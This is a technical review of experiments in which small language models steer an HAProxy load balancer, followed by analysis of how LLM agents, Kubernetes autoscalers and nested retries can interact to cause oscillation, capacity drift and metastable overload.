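Chauhan and Pendyala made the most direct measurement of a language model inside a running control loop by letting models steer HAProxy, a widely used open-source load balancer. Eight of their 15 models cut the errors that reached clients by close to 88%. In most runs, however, the model put a faulty server back into service after correctly removing it. The telemetry and the prompt probably contributed to this as much as the models did.

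### The experiment

Each test fleet had 3, 5, 7 or 9 servers, with ten simulated users per server. Every third server answered 5% of its requests with an HTTP 500 error for the whole run. With no controller, between 1.4% and 2% of all requests failed under both round-robin and least-connections routing.

Every 10 seconds, software collected readings from HAProxy and Prometheus, a monitoring system, and gave them to the model as a short table. Each row listed a server's status, weight (which sets its share of the traffic), open connections, and errors per second, averaged over two minutes. The model also received a list of recent actions. The table left out client response times, which Chauhan and Pendyala used only for scoring.

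The model could change a server's weight, drain the server (send it no new requests), enable it again, or do nothing. Guardrails then cut the plan to at most three actions per step, including at most one drain, and limited each weight change to 50 points on a scale that ran to 100.

The 15 open-weight models came from five families. The largest had 35 billion parameters, but none had more than 4 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). Chauhan and Pendyala combined the models with different reasoning settings, fleet sizes and routing rules to get 224 runs, and added 16 without a controller. Each of the 240 runs lasted 600 seconds, enough for 60 decisions.

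### Results by model and fleet size

Models with more than roughly 3 billion active parameters cut client errors by a median of about 88%. In a fleet of three servers, that lowers the error rate from 1.7% to 0.2%. The best configuration, Qwen3 4B on three servers with round-robin, cut errors by 96.9%. Models with more than 4 billion total parameters did no better than those with 4 billion. The threshold is approximate, since Gemma 4 E2B, with only 2 billion active parameters, did as well as the larger models, while Granite 4.0 Micro, with 3 billion, did worse.

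Some of the models below the threshold hardly acted. The smallest, Granite 4.0 350M, never drained a server in eight runs, and Qwen3 0.6B drained only about a third of the faulty ones. Others drained too many servers. Qwen3.5 2B caught 94% of the faulty servers, but 29% of the servers it drained were healthy. Over all runs, models never drained 93 of the faulty servers, but they drained only 34 healthy ones.

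The worst configuration was Qwen3.5 2B with reasoning switched on, in a fleet of three servers using least-connections balancing. About 13% of client requests failed, nearly eight times as many as with no controller. The faulty server alone can't explain this, because only 5% of requests would have failed even if it had received all of them. The most likely explanation is an empty pool. HAProxy returns a 503 error when it has no server for a request, and the guardrails allowed a model to drain all three servers in three consecutive steps.

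| Servers | Faulty servers | Median cut in client errors | Median time to drain every faulty server | Steps on which a guardrail fired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 90–93% | 59–79 s | 0.56% |
| 5 | 2 | 84–85% | 152–178 s | 1.79% |
| 7 | 2 | 86–90% | 170–171 s | 1.82% |
| 9 | 3 | 77% | 240–289 s | 2.38% |

The ranges cover the two routing rules, and the figures include the weak models. With nine servers, models took about four minutes or more to drain all three faulty ones, and some never did. The limit of one drain per step accounts for only 20 seconds of this delay.

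### How a correct action removes its own evidence

In 149 runs, the model drained every faulty server at some point and never drained a healthy one. In 83 of those runs, a faulty server was back in service by the last step. At least one server oscillated in 80.4% of all runs, meaning it changed between drained and active at least twice after the first drain. Nearly all of these changes affected faulty servers, which averaged 4.12 changes each, compared with 0.07 for healthy servers.

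A drained server receives no requests, so it produces no errors. Two minutes after the drain, its row shows an average error rate of 0.0, the same as a healthy server's. The prompt also instructed the model to restore weight gradually once a server's error rate "returns to 0 and stays at 0 for several intervals". A model that follows this instruction sends traffic to the server again, errors reappear, and the model drains it again.

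A rough timeline gives five changes after the first drain, close to the measured 4.12. If a model drains a server at 60 seconds, the error reading reaches zero at 180 seconds, and the model enables the server three steps later, at 210 seconds. It sees new errors at the next step and drains the server again at 250 seconds. If this cycle repeats, the model enables the server at 400 seconds, drains it at 440 and enables it again at 590.

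In control engineering terms, a server's health is unobservable while it is drained, because a repaired server and a broken one give the same readings. The table also showed that a drained server had zero connections, so a model could have inferred that a lack of errors without requests was not evidence of health. Showing "no data" instead of 0.0 would have made this easier to notice. Chauhan and Pendyala did not vary the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the oscillation came from its wording.

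Giving the faulty server a very small weight would have kept enough traffic on it to show that the fault persisted. The request counts imply about 250 requests per second for each server. In a fleet of three with round-robin, a faulty server at weight 1 beside two at weight 100 would get about four requests per second and return an error every five seconds or so. Total errors would still be 98.5% lower than without a controller. The agent could have set such a weight, but the prompt recommended a drain for removing a server fully.

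### Flapping or probing

Chauhan and Pendyala interpret these reversals in two ways. When they describe the experiment, they say a model that restores a server and then drains it again is probing for recovery. In the results, they call the same behavior instability and note that the prompt's "explicit hysteresis guidance" failed to prevent flapping. That criticism is slightly unfair to the models, since the guidance included an instruction to restore servers.

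Some probing is necessary because without it a repaired server would never return to service. Software circuit breakers send test requests for the same reason. In this experiment the fault never cleared, so putting the server back into service was wrong every time in hindsight. Testing whether the models' probing is useful would require a fault that clears during the run.

The returns seem to have done little harm. An 88% cut means the faulty servers handled only about 12% of their usual traffic, including traffic before the first drain. If they had come back at full weight on the timeline above, they would have been in full service for 150 of the 600 seconds, and the cut could have been at most 75%. Many of the returns were therefore probably at low weight, consistent with the prompt's instruction to restore weight gradually. However, the oscillation measure ignores weight, so it counts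 even a return at weight 10 as a complete reversal.

A fixed rule can also oscillate a lot while working well. Envoy, another open-source proxy, ejects a server for errors and keeps it out for a base time multiplied by the number of times in a row it has ejected that server (*Outlier detection*). The base time defaults to 30 seconds and the maximum to 300 seconds (*Outlier detection (proto)*).

Suppose a server has a permanent fault, and Envoy takes 10 seconds to detect it each time. The server then stays out for successive periods of 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 seconds, so it returns five times in a ten-minute run. This makes ten changes after the first ejection, more than twice the average for the language models. But the server is in service for only 60 of the 600 seconds, so errors fall by 90%.

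Envoy waits longer after each failed return before it tries a server again, so a permanently faulty server spends more and more of its time out of service. A good prober should behave like this. The number of changes is a poor measure of harm because it can't distinguish such a prober from a model that repeats the same failed test at a steady pace. The final state is more worrying, because only 30.4% of the LLM runs ended with exactly the faulty servers drained.

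### Fixed rules as a missing comparison

Chauhan and Pendyala compared the models against a baseline with no controller. A fixed rule would have been a harder comparison, although Envoy's default settings would probably have missed this fault. One default rule ejects a server after five errors in a row. When 5% of requests fail at random, the chance that any given five consecutive requests all fail is about 3 in 10 million.

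Another rule looks for servers whose success rate is at least 1.9 standard deviations below the fleet's average. If a fraction $f$ of the servers share the same fault and the rest are perfect, the faulty ones lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

standard deviations below the average. With a third of the fleet faulty, this is only 1.41, so the rule does nothing. There are too many faulty servers for any of them to count as an outlier.

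Envoy has a third rule, off by default, that ejects any server whose failure percentage exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule would catch the fault within a check or two if an operator set the threshold to 3%, raised the limit on how much of the fleet Envoy may eject (10% by default), and, for the smallest test, lowered the minimum fleet size. The language models needed no such tuning, but their prompt did set a threshold by defining any server with an error rate above zero as a problem. A short script with the same threshold would have been a fair baseline.

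HAProxy can also remove failing servers by rule. In an example from HAProxy's *Circuit breakers*, the load balancer marks a server as down after 50 errors and then tests it once a second. After 30 successful tests in a row, it returns the server to service and raises the traffic gradually over 20 seconds. According to HAProxy's *health checks*, these tests continue while the server is out of rotation, so HAProxy can detect recovery without sending it user traffic.

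Even so, a fault that affects only 5% of requests is hard to detect this way. If the tests fail at the same 5% rate, a given series of 30 has a 21% chance of passing, and the broken server returns after about 73 seconds on average. If the tests use a page that always works, the server always returns after 30 seconds. Envoy also warns that a health check can bring a failing server back too early if it doesn't test real traffic.

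### The effect of slow answers

Reasoning text takes time to generate, and the control loop ran on a 10-second schedule.

| Setting | Median tokens per step | Median time between steps | Median steps completed, of 60 | Median cut in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning off | 157 | 10 s | 60 | 86.6% |
| Reasoning on | 1,546 | 12 s | 50 | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 166 | 10 s | 60 | 88.5% |
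| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 689 | 10 s | 60 | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 3,428 | 18 s | 27.5 | 74.0% |

The first two rows cover the Qwen and Gemma models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it on raised token use about tenfold, and 73% of the runs with reasoning fell behind schedule. It hardly changed how much the agents reduced errors. Runs with reasoning ended with the right servers drained more often (38.4% against 22.3% without reasoning), but they also changed servers' states more often (8.6 times per run against 6.1).

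GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, did clearly worse at high effort, where every run fell behind. Part of the loss is due to late detection. A model that checks the telemetry six times before draining a server takes 60 seconds at the normal pace of one step every 10 seconds, but 108 seconds at one step every 18 seconds. The extra 48 seconds are 8% of the run, a little over half of the gap between high and low effort. With only eight runs at each effort level, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

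The fault stayed the same throughout these runs, so a slow model could not overcorrect for a fault that had already cleared. The runs therefore barely test the kind of delay that makes a loop oscillate. A delay of 18 seconds might do more damage in a system that changes by itself.

*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) avoids the problem with a version of the slow-supervisor arrangement that Du and Chan recommend. The model writes a configuration once for each new goal from the operator, and a fast, deterministic controller does the rest.

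### Load on the remaining servers

Draining a third of the fleet gives every remaining server 50% more work. With models that have at least 3 billion active parameters, the 95th-percentile response time (p95, which only 5% of requests exceed) rose from 15.6 milliseconds without a controller to 40.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.6. The 99th percentile rose from 17.7 to 49.0 milliseconds, a factor of 2.8. The median stayed at about 12 milliseconds, so most clients would not have noticed.

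The p95 latency rose from 26–28 milliseconds with three servers to 45–47 milliseconds with nine. Chauhan and Pendyala attribute the increase to the larger share of drained servers, but a third of the servers were faulty in both fleets, so this explanation is incomplete.

These figures may understate the harm in production. Each simulated user waited for a response before sending another request, so the load fell when the servers slowed down. The runs with the larger models had about 8% fewer requests than the runs without a controller. In production, clients that arrive independently would keep sending requests during a slowdown. The test also had no autoscaler or other controller competing with the model, and an autoscaler might react to the higher load per server.

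### Guardrails

The guardrails fired on 1.63% of all decision steps. They reduced an oversized weight change on 120 steps, blocked extra drains on 62, and removed surplus actions on 12. Qwen3.5 0.8B triggered them on 5.2% of its steps, while Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B never did.

Chauhan and Pendyala conclude that guardrails make unstable models safe enough to deploy, and that limiting drains to one per step prevents the overreaction behind the worst results. The evidence for this is weak because every run had guardrails, so there is no baseline without them. The worst run happened despite the guardrails, in a fleet of three, where the drain limit had no effect because no model ever proposed more than one drain in a step.

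Two useful limits were missing: a cap on the total number of drained servers, and a minimum time, enforced in code, that a server must stay drained. The cap, like Envoy's cap on ejections, would have stopped a model from emptying the pool one server at a time.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, tested both kinds of limit on a 5G network with a simulated radio link. Their two agents followed fixed rules and contained no language model. One reserved more radio capacity for delay-sensitive traffic whenever latency was too high. The other saved energy by reducing the total capacity whenever some of it was idle. Each could undo the other's work, and the total capacity swung by an average of 8.4 units out of 51, whereas it stayed constant when the first agent ran alone.

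Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then added an arbiter, a program that checked every proposed change. It rejected changes that would reserve more than the total capacity, changes made within eight seconds of the last one to the same setting, and changes too small to matter. The average swing fell to 0.4 units. Of 548 rejections, 537 came from the check on total capacity and 11 from the eight-second wait. This suggests a cap on drained servers might matter more than a minimum wait, although steering a load balancer with one agent differs from the problem they studied.

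With the arbiter, the other traffic missed its throughput target in 0.3% of measurements, down from 40.2%, but the delay-sensitive traffic missed its own target more often, in 92.9% of measurements instead of 84.5%. The evidence for repeated oscillation is weak, because when the load rose a second time without the arbiter, total capacity changed in only three of the five runs.

### Temporary faults, other controllers and stronger models

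All the HAProxy runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary with different traffic and errors. They also cover only one load balancer and one permanent fault. Other experiments from 2026 address some of these limitations, though none repeats the same test under new conditions.

In *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents*, Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini (2026) tested how Qwen3-8B handled a temporary fault. The model chose the traffic-control settings for a simulated 5G link whose capacity fell from about 24 to 11.5 megabits per second after one minute and recovered about 95 seconds later. Over ten runs, the system met all its service targets about 88% of the time while the link was degraded, compared with about 40% for a fixed configuration. The model limited bulk traffic to about 11 megabits per second but didn't stop it, so the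 link continued to produce measurements, unlike a drained server.

This link also had another controller, TCP congestion control, in which each sender of bulk traffic adjusts its own rate in response to signs of congestion. In a separate test, the operator's goals changed during the run. After the model installed new settings, performance dipped while queues emptied and the TCP senders adapted, then recovered. The model took 1.47 seconds per decision. Code checked every setting and kept the numbers within fixed ranges. As in the HAProxy test, the baseline was a configuration that could not adapt.

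In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the congestion controller in a network simulation, where it set how much data a sender could have in transit. They made it wait at least two seconds between interventions so that the effect of one would show in the measurements before the next. The model reduced latency by up to 50% with almost no loss of throughput. But when its connections shared a link with conventional algorithms, those algorithms increased their sending faster and took more of the capacity. A controller that performs well alone can therefore lose capacity to a more aggressive one without any oscillation.

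Waiting between changes does not always help. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) tested a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that adjusted the goals of a learning program, which divided a simulated satellite's capacity among its beams. On unfamiliar traffic patterns the system carried 45 megabits per second, compared with 306 when fixed rules adjusted the goals and 325 when a small neural network did. Li attributes the poor result to swings in the model's output. But frequent changes also reduced throughput when no language model made them. Carefully tuned goals that changed often gave 103 megabits per second, while nearly constant ones gave 342. Limiting changes to one every 1,000 steps lowered throughput from 83 to 35 megabits per second, apparently because the learning program needed its goals to stay constant for much longer than that.

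The models in these experiments are small or old, and current frontier models can do the relevant mathematics. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 analyzed feedback loops for four systems on paper. Both correctly judged whether each loop was stable, which gains kept it stable, and whether it would settle into a steady oscillation. No one seems to have published a run of a frontier model on a live load balancer. A stronger model might realize that a drained server's zero error rate doesn't show that the server is healthy, and it might more reliably follow the instruction to restore the server.

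## Autoscalers and agents that change capacity

The load-balancer tests kept the number of servers fixed. In production, an autoscaler changes that number, and an LLM agent with access to the same cluster can change it too, along with the size of each server and the autoscaler's settings. Simple arithmetic shows that the autoscaler and the agent can keep raising and lowering capacity indefinitely while demand stays constant. How often this happens with real language models is mostly unknown, because research on models that scale systems has measured latency, throughput and cost rather than these swings.

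### How the Kubernetes autoscaler works

When the Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler applies its formula to processor load, it measures load as a percentage of the request, the processor time reserved for each replica. For example, a replica that requests 500 millicores (thousandths of a core) and uses 300 is at 60%.

At each check, the autoscaler averages these percentages over the replicas, leaving out any that are still starting. If the result calls for more replicas, it recalculates with the starting ones counted at 0%. The earlier service, with a target of 60%, grew from four replicas at 90% to six. Fifteen seconds later, the two new replicas aren't ready and the four old ones are still at 90%. Averaging only the old ones would call for 6 × 90/60 = 9 replicas. Counting the new ones at 0% brings the average down to 60%, so the autoscaler does nothing, in effect allowing for the replicas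 it has already added.

If an operator has configured several metrics, the autoscaler works out a number for each and uses the largest. It then looks back over its recommendations from the last five minutes and takes the highest, so a short dip in load doesn't remove replicas. These are the current defaults in the documentation from Kubernetes:

| Setting | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Time between checks | 15 seconds |
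| Tolerance around the target | 10% in either direction |
| Look-back before removing replicas | 300 seconds |
| Look-back before adding replicas | None |
| Most it can add in 15 seconds | 4 replicas or 100% of the current number, whichever is larger |
| Most it can remove in 15 seconds | 100%, down to the configured minimum |

Kubernetes (2025) describes the tolerance as a form of hysteresis. Older versions of Kubernetes had one tolerance for the whole cluster, which is coarse for a large service, since 10% of 1,000 replicas is 100. Operators can now set a tolerance for each autoscaler.

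In *On the Stability of the Kubernetes Horizontal Autoscaler Control Loop*, Serracanta, Lukacs and colleagues (2025) modelled this loop with control theory, simulated it and ran it on a testbed. With fixed settings, processor use met its target and the system lost no traffic after a transition period.

The formula itself suggests why. Let $D$ be the total demand in millicores, $N$ the number of replicas, $r$ the request per replica and $u$ the target. The measured load is $D/(Nr)$, so

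$$N_{\text{new}} = \left\lceil N \times \frac{D/(Nr)}{u} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{D}{r\,u} \right\rceil$$

The current number of replicas cancels out, so with fresh readings, one correction is enough from any starting point unless the tolerance or the limit on additions restricts it. But the result depends on $r$, which an agent can change.

### A swing between 8 and 15 replicas

Suppose a service always needs 4,500 millicores and its autoscaler targets 60% CPU utilization. An agent that responds to latency alarms doubles each replica's CPU request. Later, a second agent that looks for savings halves it.

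| Event | Request | Replicas | Reading | Autoscaler's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 500 | 15 | 60% | 15 |
| First agent doubles the request | 1,000 | 15 | 30% | 7.5, rounded up to 8 |
| Autoscaler removes 7 replicas | 1,000 | 8 | 56.25% | 8, within tolerance |
| Second agent halves the request | 500 | 8 | 112.5% | 15 |
| Autoscaler adds 7 replicas | 500 | 15 | 60% | 15 |

The service is back in its original state, and the next latency alarm can restart the cycle. The autoscaler calculated the right number each time for the request it was given. The tolerance doesn't prevent the cycle, because readings of 30% and 112.5% are far outside it.

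The five-minute look-back helps only if the agents reverse each other quickly. The autoscaler keeps all 15 replicas for five minutes after the first change, so if the second agent acts within that time, the replica count stays the same. An hourly cost review would come too late. The autoscaler can scale back up in one check because it can add up to eight replicas at once.

The first agent's change also fails to add the intended capacity. Doubling the request raises the total reserved from 7,500 to 15,000 millicores, but the autoscaler then cuts it to 8,000. When the second agent halves the request, the eight replicas reserve only 4,000 in total, which is less than the service needs. The reading of 112.5% is possible only if replicas may use more than they reserve. If a hard limit caps each replica at 500 millicores, the service falls behind until new replicas start.

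A single agent can leave a service short of CPU by repeating its remedy. Suppose the latency alarm returns with eight replicas running, and the first agent doubles the CPU request per replica again, to 2,000 millicores. The autoscaler cuts the service to four replicas. If the program is single-threaded, each replica can use at most one core, so four can supply only 4,000 of the 4,500 millicores needed. Each replica then uses 1,000 of its requested 2,000 millicores, or 50%, which is below the autoscaler's target, so it adds no replicas.

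An operator can prevent this by giving the autoscaler a target in absolute units, such as 300 millicores per replica. Doubling the request then leaves the reading at 300 and the number of replicas at 15. Rolik and Volkov (2024), in *Method of Horizontal Pod Scaling in Kubernetes to Omit Overregulation*, note that several earlier publications also prefer absolute values because they reduce the risk of overshoot. The two agents would still disagree about the request, but their disagreement would no longer cause the autoscaler to change the number of replicas.

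Adding a second metric also prevents the cut to eight replicas. If the autoscaler also tracks requests per second and needs 15 replicas by that metric, it uses the larger number.

### Agents that set the number of replicas directly

An agent can also set the number of replicas directly. If it raises the number from 15 to 20, measured utilization falls to 45% and the autoscaler returns the number to 15 within about five minutes of the new replicas taking up load. The agent has a latency target and the autoscaler has a utilization target, and there may be no number of replicas that meets both. Unlike the two controllers derived earlier, whose gains added up because they were correcting the same error, these two are correcting different errors, so lowering both gains would slow the conflict without ending it. The agent would do better to raise the autoscaler's minimum to 20 replicas or lower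 its utilization target.

An agent may change the replica count without intending to. Kubernetes services usually have a configuration file, which may contain a replica count from before the autoscaler existed. The Kubernetes documentation warns that applying such a file resets the service to that count, which can cause thrashing. If the file specifies four replicas, an agent that edits an unrelated memory setting and applies the file cuts the service from 15 replicas to 4. The reading jumps to 225%. The autoscaler can raise the count only to 8 at its first check and to 15 at the next, and the new replicas still have to start. If the agent responds to the resulting errors by editing and applying the same file again, it will cause another drop.

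Setting the count to zero is worse, because Kubernetes then switches off autoscaling for that service if the autoscaler's minimum is above zero. An agent that shuts down an idle service overnight to save money therefore also disables the controller that would have restored it in the morning.

### Horizontal and vertical scaling

Horizontal scaling changes the number of replicas, and vertical scaling changes the resources each replica has. Kubernetes has a separate Vertical Pod Autoscaler that recommends or applies new resource requests. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) describes the platform's autoscalers as "largely independent control loops". The guide *Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA)* advises against using the horizontal and vertical autoscalers on the same resource.

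A vertical and a horizontal autoscaler can keep adding replicas without any agent involved. Suppose the vertical autoscaler sets each replica's CPU request 25% above its actual use, which puts utilization at 80%. The horizontal autoscaler has a 60% target, so it multiplies the number of replicas by 80/60. Each replica then does less work, the vertical autoscaler lowers the request to match, and utilization returns to 80%. Starting from 15, the number of replicas rises to 20, 27, 36, 48 and on up to the configured maximum, while demand stays at 4,500 millicores.

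If the vertical autoscaler instead sets requests at twice the actual use, measured utilization is always 50% and the number of replicas falls from 15 to 13, 11, 10 and so on, stopping at 5 only because the formula rounds up. The loop has a true equilibrium only if the vertical autoscaler's margin matches the horizontal target. Averaging use over hours would slow the drift but not remove it.

An LLM agent told to trim requests to actual use plus a safety margin does the same job as the vertical autoscaler and would cause the same drift. The agent might notice the growing number of replicas and stop, which a simple controller can't do. But it would have to check the replica count, and the requests it is trimming look reasonable at every step.

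### Start-up delay and moving bottlenecks

Discounting replicas that are still starting keeps the autoscaler from requesting the same capacity twice, but it doesn't make them start faster. New replicas may become ready only after a short traffic spike has passed.

Rolik and Volkov produced this kind of overshoot in a small test with no LLM agent. They sent a burst of web requests to a single-threaded program and changed how often the autoscaler checked its metrics. With the longer interval, the autoscaler responded about 25 seconds after the load spiked and started too many replicas. With the shorter interval, it detected that the load had already dropped and did not overshoot. The evidence is weak because the paper shows one run per setting, and its text and captions are inconsistent about whether the longer interval was 15 or 20 seconds.

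They also describe a real outage in a chat application, again without an LLM agent. One tier of the application held users' connections and scaled with the number of connections. That tier called a configuration service, which scaled with processor load and queried a database directly. When user load jumped, the configuration service scaled up too far and its queries piled up at the database, which failed over to another server. Two more waves of queued queries followed and caused a second failover. As a temporary fix, the engineers capped the number of configuration service replicas.

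Rolik and Volkov attribute the outage partly to the configuration service not limiting its outgoing requests. Scaling up a stage can remove a bottleneck and send more traffic to the next stage, which may not be able to grow. Before the scale-up, later stages can look healthy because the bottleneck shields them from the full load. Serracanta and colleagues extended their model to whole graphs of connected services to study how one scaling decision affects the others.

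Suppose an agent that judges its actions by overall latency correctly scales up the slowest stage, but latency stays high because the next stage is now the slowest. The agent could wrongly conclude that the first change was too small and scale the same stage again, which would send even more traffic to the new bottleneck. To avoid this, it needs separate measurements for each stage.

An autoscaler also needs the right metric, as GitHub learned from one that tracked the wrong one. Processor use is a poor metric for LLM agents because an agent uses almost no local processor time while it waits for a remote model. A service full of busy agents can therefore look idle.

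### Language models as autoscalers

In *ORACL*, Bai, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to diagnose slow services and change their number of replicas, processor allowance and memory. Its prompt describes how the services call one another and how long each takes to start, which gives it information about bottlenecks and delay that the Kubernetes formula lacks. A separate program forecasts the load, and a rule-based check rejects obviously unsafe actions.

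The system converts measurements into categories such as low, medium and high, because language models can have trouble telling 80% from 85%. This may act like a tolerance, since small changes within a category don't alter the model's input. But at a boundary, a tiny change in load could move the reading into the next category and trigger a full scaling action.

The team tested ORACL on a five-machine Kubernetes cluster with two sample applications, Sock Shop and Train Ticket. On Sock Shop, the competing systems had only 24 hours of training data. ORACL's average response time after the first period was 162 milliseconds, compared with 206 for FIRM, a reinforcement learner, and 269 for a scaler with a fixed 75% processor target. On Train Ticket, which has about 40 services, the competitors were fully trained. FIRM handled about 750 requests per second and ORACL about 730, and ORACL's average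 response time was around 10% higher.

Bai and colleagues describe ORACL's throughput as the most stable on Sock Shop, but they did not measure oscillation in the number of replicas. They divided test runs of 500 and 5,000 minutes into five equal periods and reported averages for each, so each period lasted at least 100 minutes. A service that swung between 8 and 15 replicas every ten minutes could still have a steady average across these periods.

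The paper compares ORACL with other autoscalers but doesn't report running any of them alongside it. But the Train Ticket test used several copies of the model, each managing part of the application. When their decisions conflicted, the system chose the one that provided more resources. This stops two copies from undoing each other's changes, but it biases the system toward spending more. In several experiments, the model exceeded its time limit and the system stalled briefly.

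Looking for oscillation would be safer in simulation. *Licence to Scale*, a 2025 simulation environment that could be used for this, models how processor use, memory, resource limits and latency affect one another in applications of any size. It supports LLM agents and reinforcement learners, and can introduce failures. Its stated task is to minimize cost while meeting service targets "with minimal intervention", which would penalize needless scaling. The abstract includes no results on oscillation and no mention of a second autoscaler.

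*Agentic Autoscaling through Worker-Pool Orchestration for LLM-driven Text Classification* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) uses fixed thresholds, rather than a language model, to decide when to scale. The workers run language models that sort news articles and text messages. The controller adds up to two workers when more than three to five tasks are waiting or more than 80% of workers are busy. It removes up to two when the queue is empty and fewer than 20% are busy. It waits 4 to 10 seconds between changes.

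The wide gap between the 20% and 80% thresholds is a good example of hysteresis. Removing two workers from a pool of eight that is 20% busy raises the figure only to about 27%, far below the 80% at which workers are added. In the test, which ran no other autoscaler, the pool grew to eight workers during a burst of tasks and shrank to seven afterward. The paper reports queue length, latency and throughput but no measure of oscillation, and a single burst followed by a quiet period would hardly reveal repeated swings.

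The comparison with a fixed pool has problems too. The paper reports queues of up to 225 tasks, although each test had only 200. It also reports that autoscaling raised the same model's accuracy on the same news articles from 75.2% to 84.5%, but the number of workers shouldn't affect accuracy.

### Measuring stability by churn

Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, measured replica churn, which adds up every change in the number of replicas:

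$$\text{churn} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |N_t - N_{t-1}|$$

A service that goes from 15 to 8 replicas and back has a churn of 14. The agent is a reinforcement learner, not an LLM. Once a minute it sets the utilization target of a running Kubernetes autoscaler to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and it can also raise the rate of incoming requests. The baselines were a simpler learner, a Kubernetes autoscaler with a fixed 50% target, and KEDA, which scales on the request rate. Each test lasted 1,000 minutes and replayed real traffic.

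| Controller | Average replicas | Churn | Churn per average replica | Minutes with mean latency within 50 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEDA, two clusters | 47 and 48 | 2,230 and 2,325 | 47 and 49 | 100% |
| Kubernetes, fixed target | 1.5 | 97 | 64 | 43.5% |
| Simpler learner | 1.3 | 52 | 41 | 49.6% |
| Main learner | 11.7 | 929 | 79 | 98.8% |

The two controllers with the lowest churn also had the worst latency, because they ran too few replicas and hardly reacted to demand. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that churn alone is not a reliable indicator of stability. They report that their agent had 59% less churn than KEDA, but KEDA also ran about four times as many replicas on average, so the agent had more churn per replica.

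The fixed-target result is a weak reference point because it comes from one run on one cluster, with a 30-second look-back before removing replicas instead of the default 300 seconds. The main learner also chose the 30% target for most of the test, so an ordinary autoscaler fixed at 30% might have done nearly as well. *ScaleBench* (2026) found that the target alone had a large effect. With a Kubernetes autoscaler labelled HPA-50, 1.00% of requests exceeded the latency limit, compared with 4.71% for HPA-80 and 29.50% for PBScaler, a research autoscaler.

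*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) shows how much it can matter how a baseline is implemented. In an earlier comparison with a learned autoscaler, the threshold controller switched between extremes, partly because of how it was programmed. The paper replaced it with an equivalent of the Kubernetes autoscaler, including the 10% tolerance and the 300-second look-back. In the test's "clean" condition, the threshold controller's cost advantage over the learned autoscaler shrank from 85.8 to 31.6. An LLM autoscaler needs to be compared with the same kind of baseline before anyone can credit it with reducing oscillation.

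The average number of replicas over a whole run doesn't show oscillation. A service that stays at 10 replicas has the same average as one that alternates between 5 and 15. Churn distinguishes the two, but it also counts changes that demand required. A service that grows from 1 replica to 100 for a busy day and returns to 1 has a churn of 198 but changes direction only once.

Holding demand constant removes this ambiguity, because after the first adjustment every further change comes from the controllers. With real traffic, a tester could subtract the churn that demand required from the total churn, and count how often the number of replicas reverses direction. Running the autoscaler alone, the agent alone and then both on the same traffic would show how much of the movement comes from their interaction. The tester should record the number of replicas at least as often as the autoscaler runs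 its checks, because readings taken once a minute can miss a swing that starts and ends between them.

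## Retry logic and load that sustains itself

An autoscaler counts every request as demand, but during an outage many of those requests may be retries. Retries work well in a healthy system, where retrying each failed request once cuts a random failure rate of 1% to 0.01%, but they make an overload worse.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, gives an example that starts with an overload of 1%. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients send those again a second later. The server then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then receives 10,300, and so on, although user demand hasn't changed.

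### How attempts multiply

Large services have several layers, and each layer may retry on its own. In another of Google's examples, a browser script, a frontend and a backend each make up to four attempts. If the database at the bottom is overloaded and rejects every request, one user click produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to query it.

An LLM agent adds more layers on top. The software library that sends the agent's requests may retry them. If the library gives up, the harness may run the whole tool call again. If that fails too, the error message goes into the model's next input, and the model may repeat the call, change its arguments, or try a different tool that depends on the same database. With some made-up but ordinary settings, the attempts add up like this:

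| Layer | Attempts at this layer | Attempts so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls the tool | 4 | 4 |
| Harness runs each call | 2 | 8 |
| Library sends each request | 3 | 24 |
| Backend queries the database | 4 | 96 |

An engineer who reviewed any one of these settings would probably approve it.

Nested retries that stop at the first success behave like a single loop whose limit is the product of all the limits, but this larger limit adds few attempts when the failure rate is low. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$ and the combined limit is $n$ attempts, the average number of attempts is $(1-p^n)/(1-p)$.

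| Failure rate | Average attempts, limit 4 | Average attempts, limit 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 4 | 96 |

A test that makes 10% of requests fail would therefore miss the problem completely.

An agent that can't resume after a failure adds even more load, because if the last of 20 tool calls fails for good, the agent has to make all 20 again.

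### Metastable failure

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this kind of failure and proposed a general framework for it, using examples from years of operating large systems.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) restates the definitions. A system is stable if its load is low enough that it recovers from a temporary overload by itself. It is vulnerable if it handles its normal load but might not recover from an overload. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some servers, pushes a vulnerable system into overload, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it there. Removing the trigger doesn't end the failure, because by then the system's own reactions are producing the excess load.

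Operators run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second, and adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

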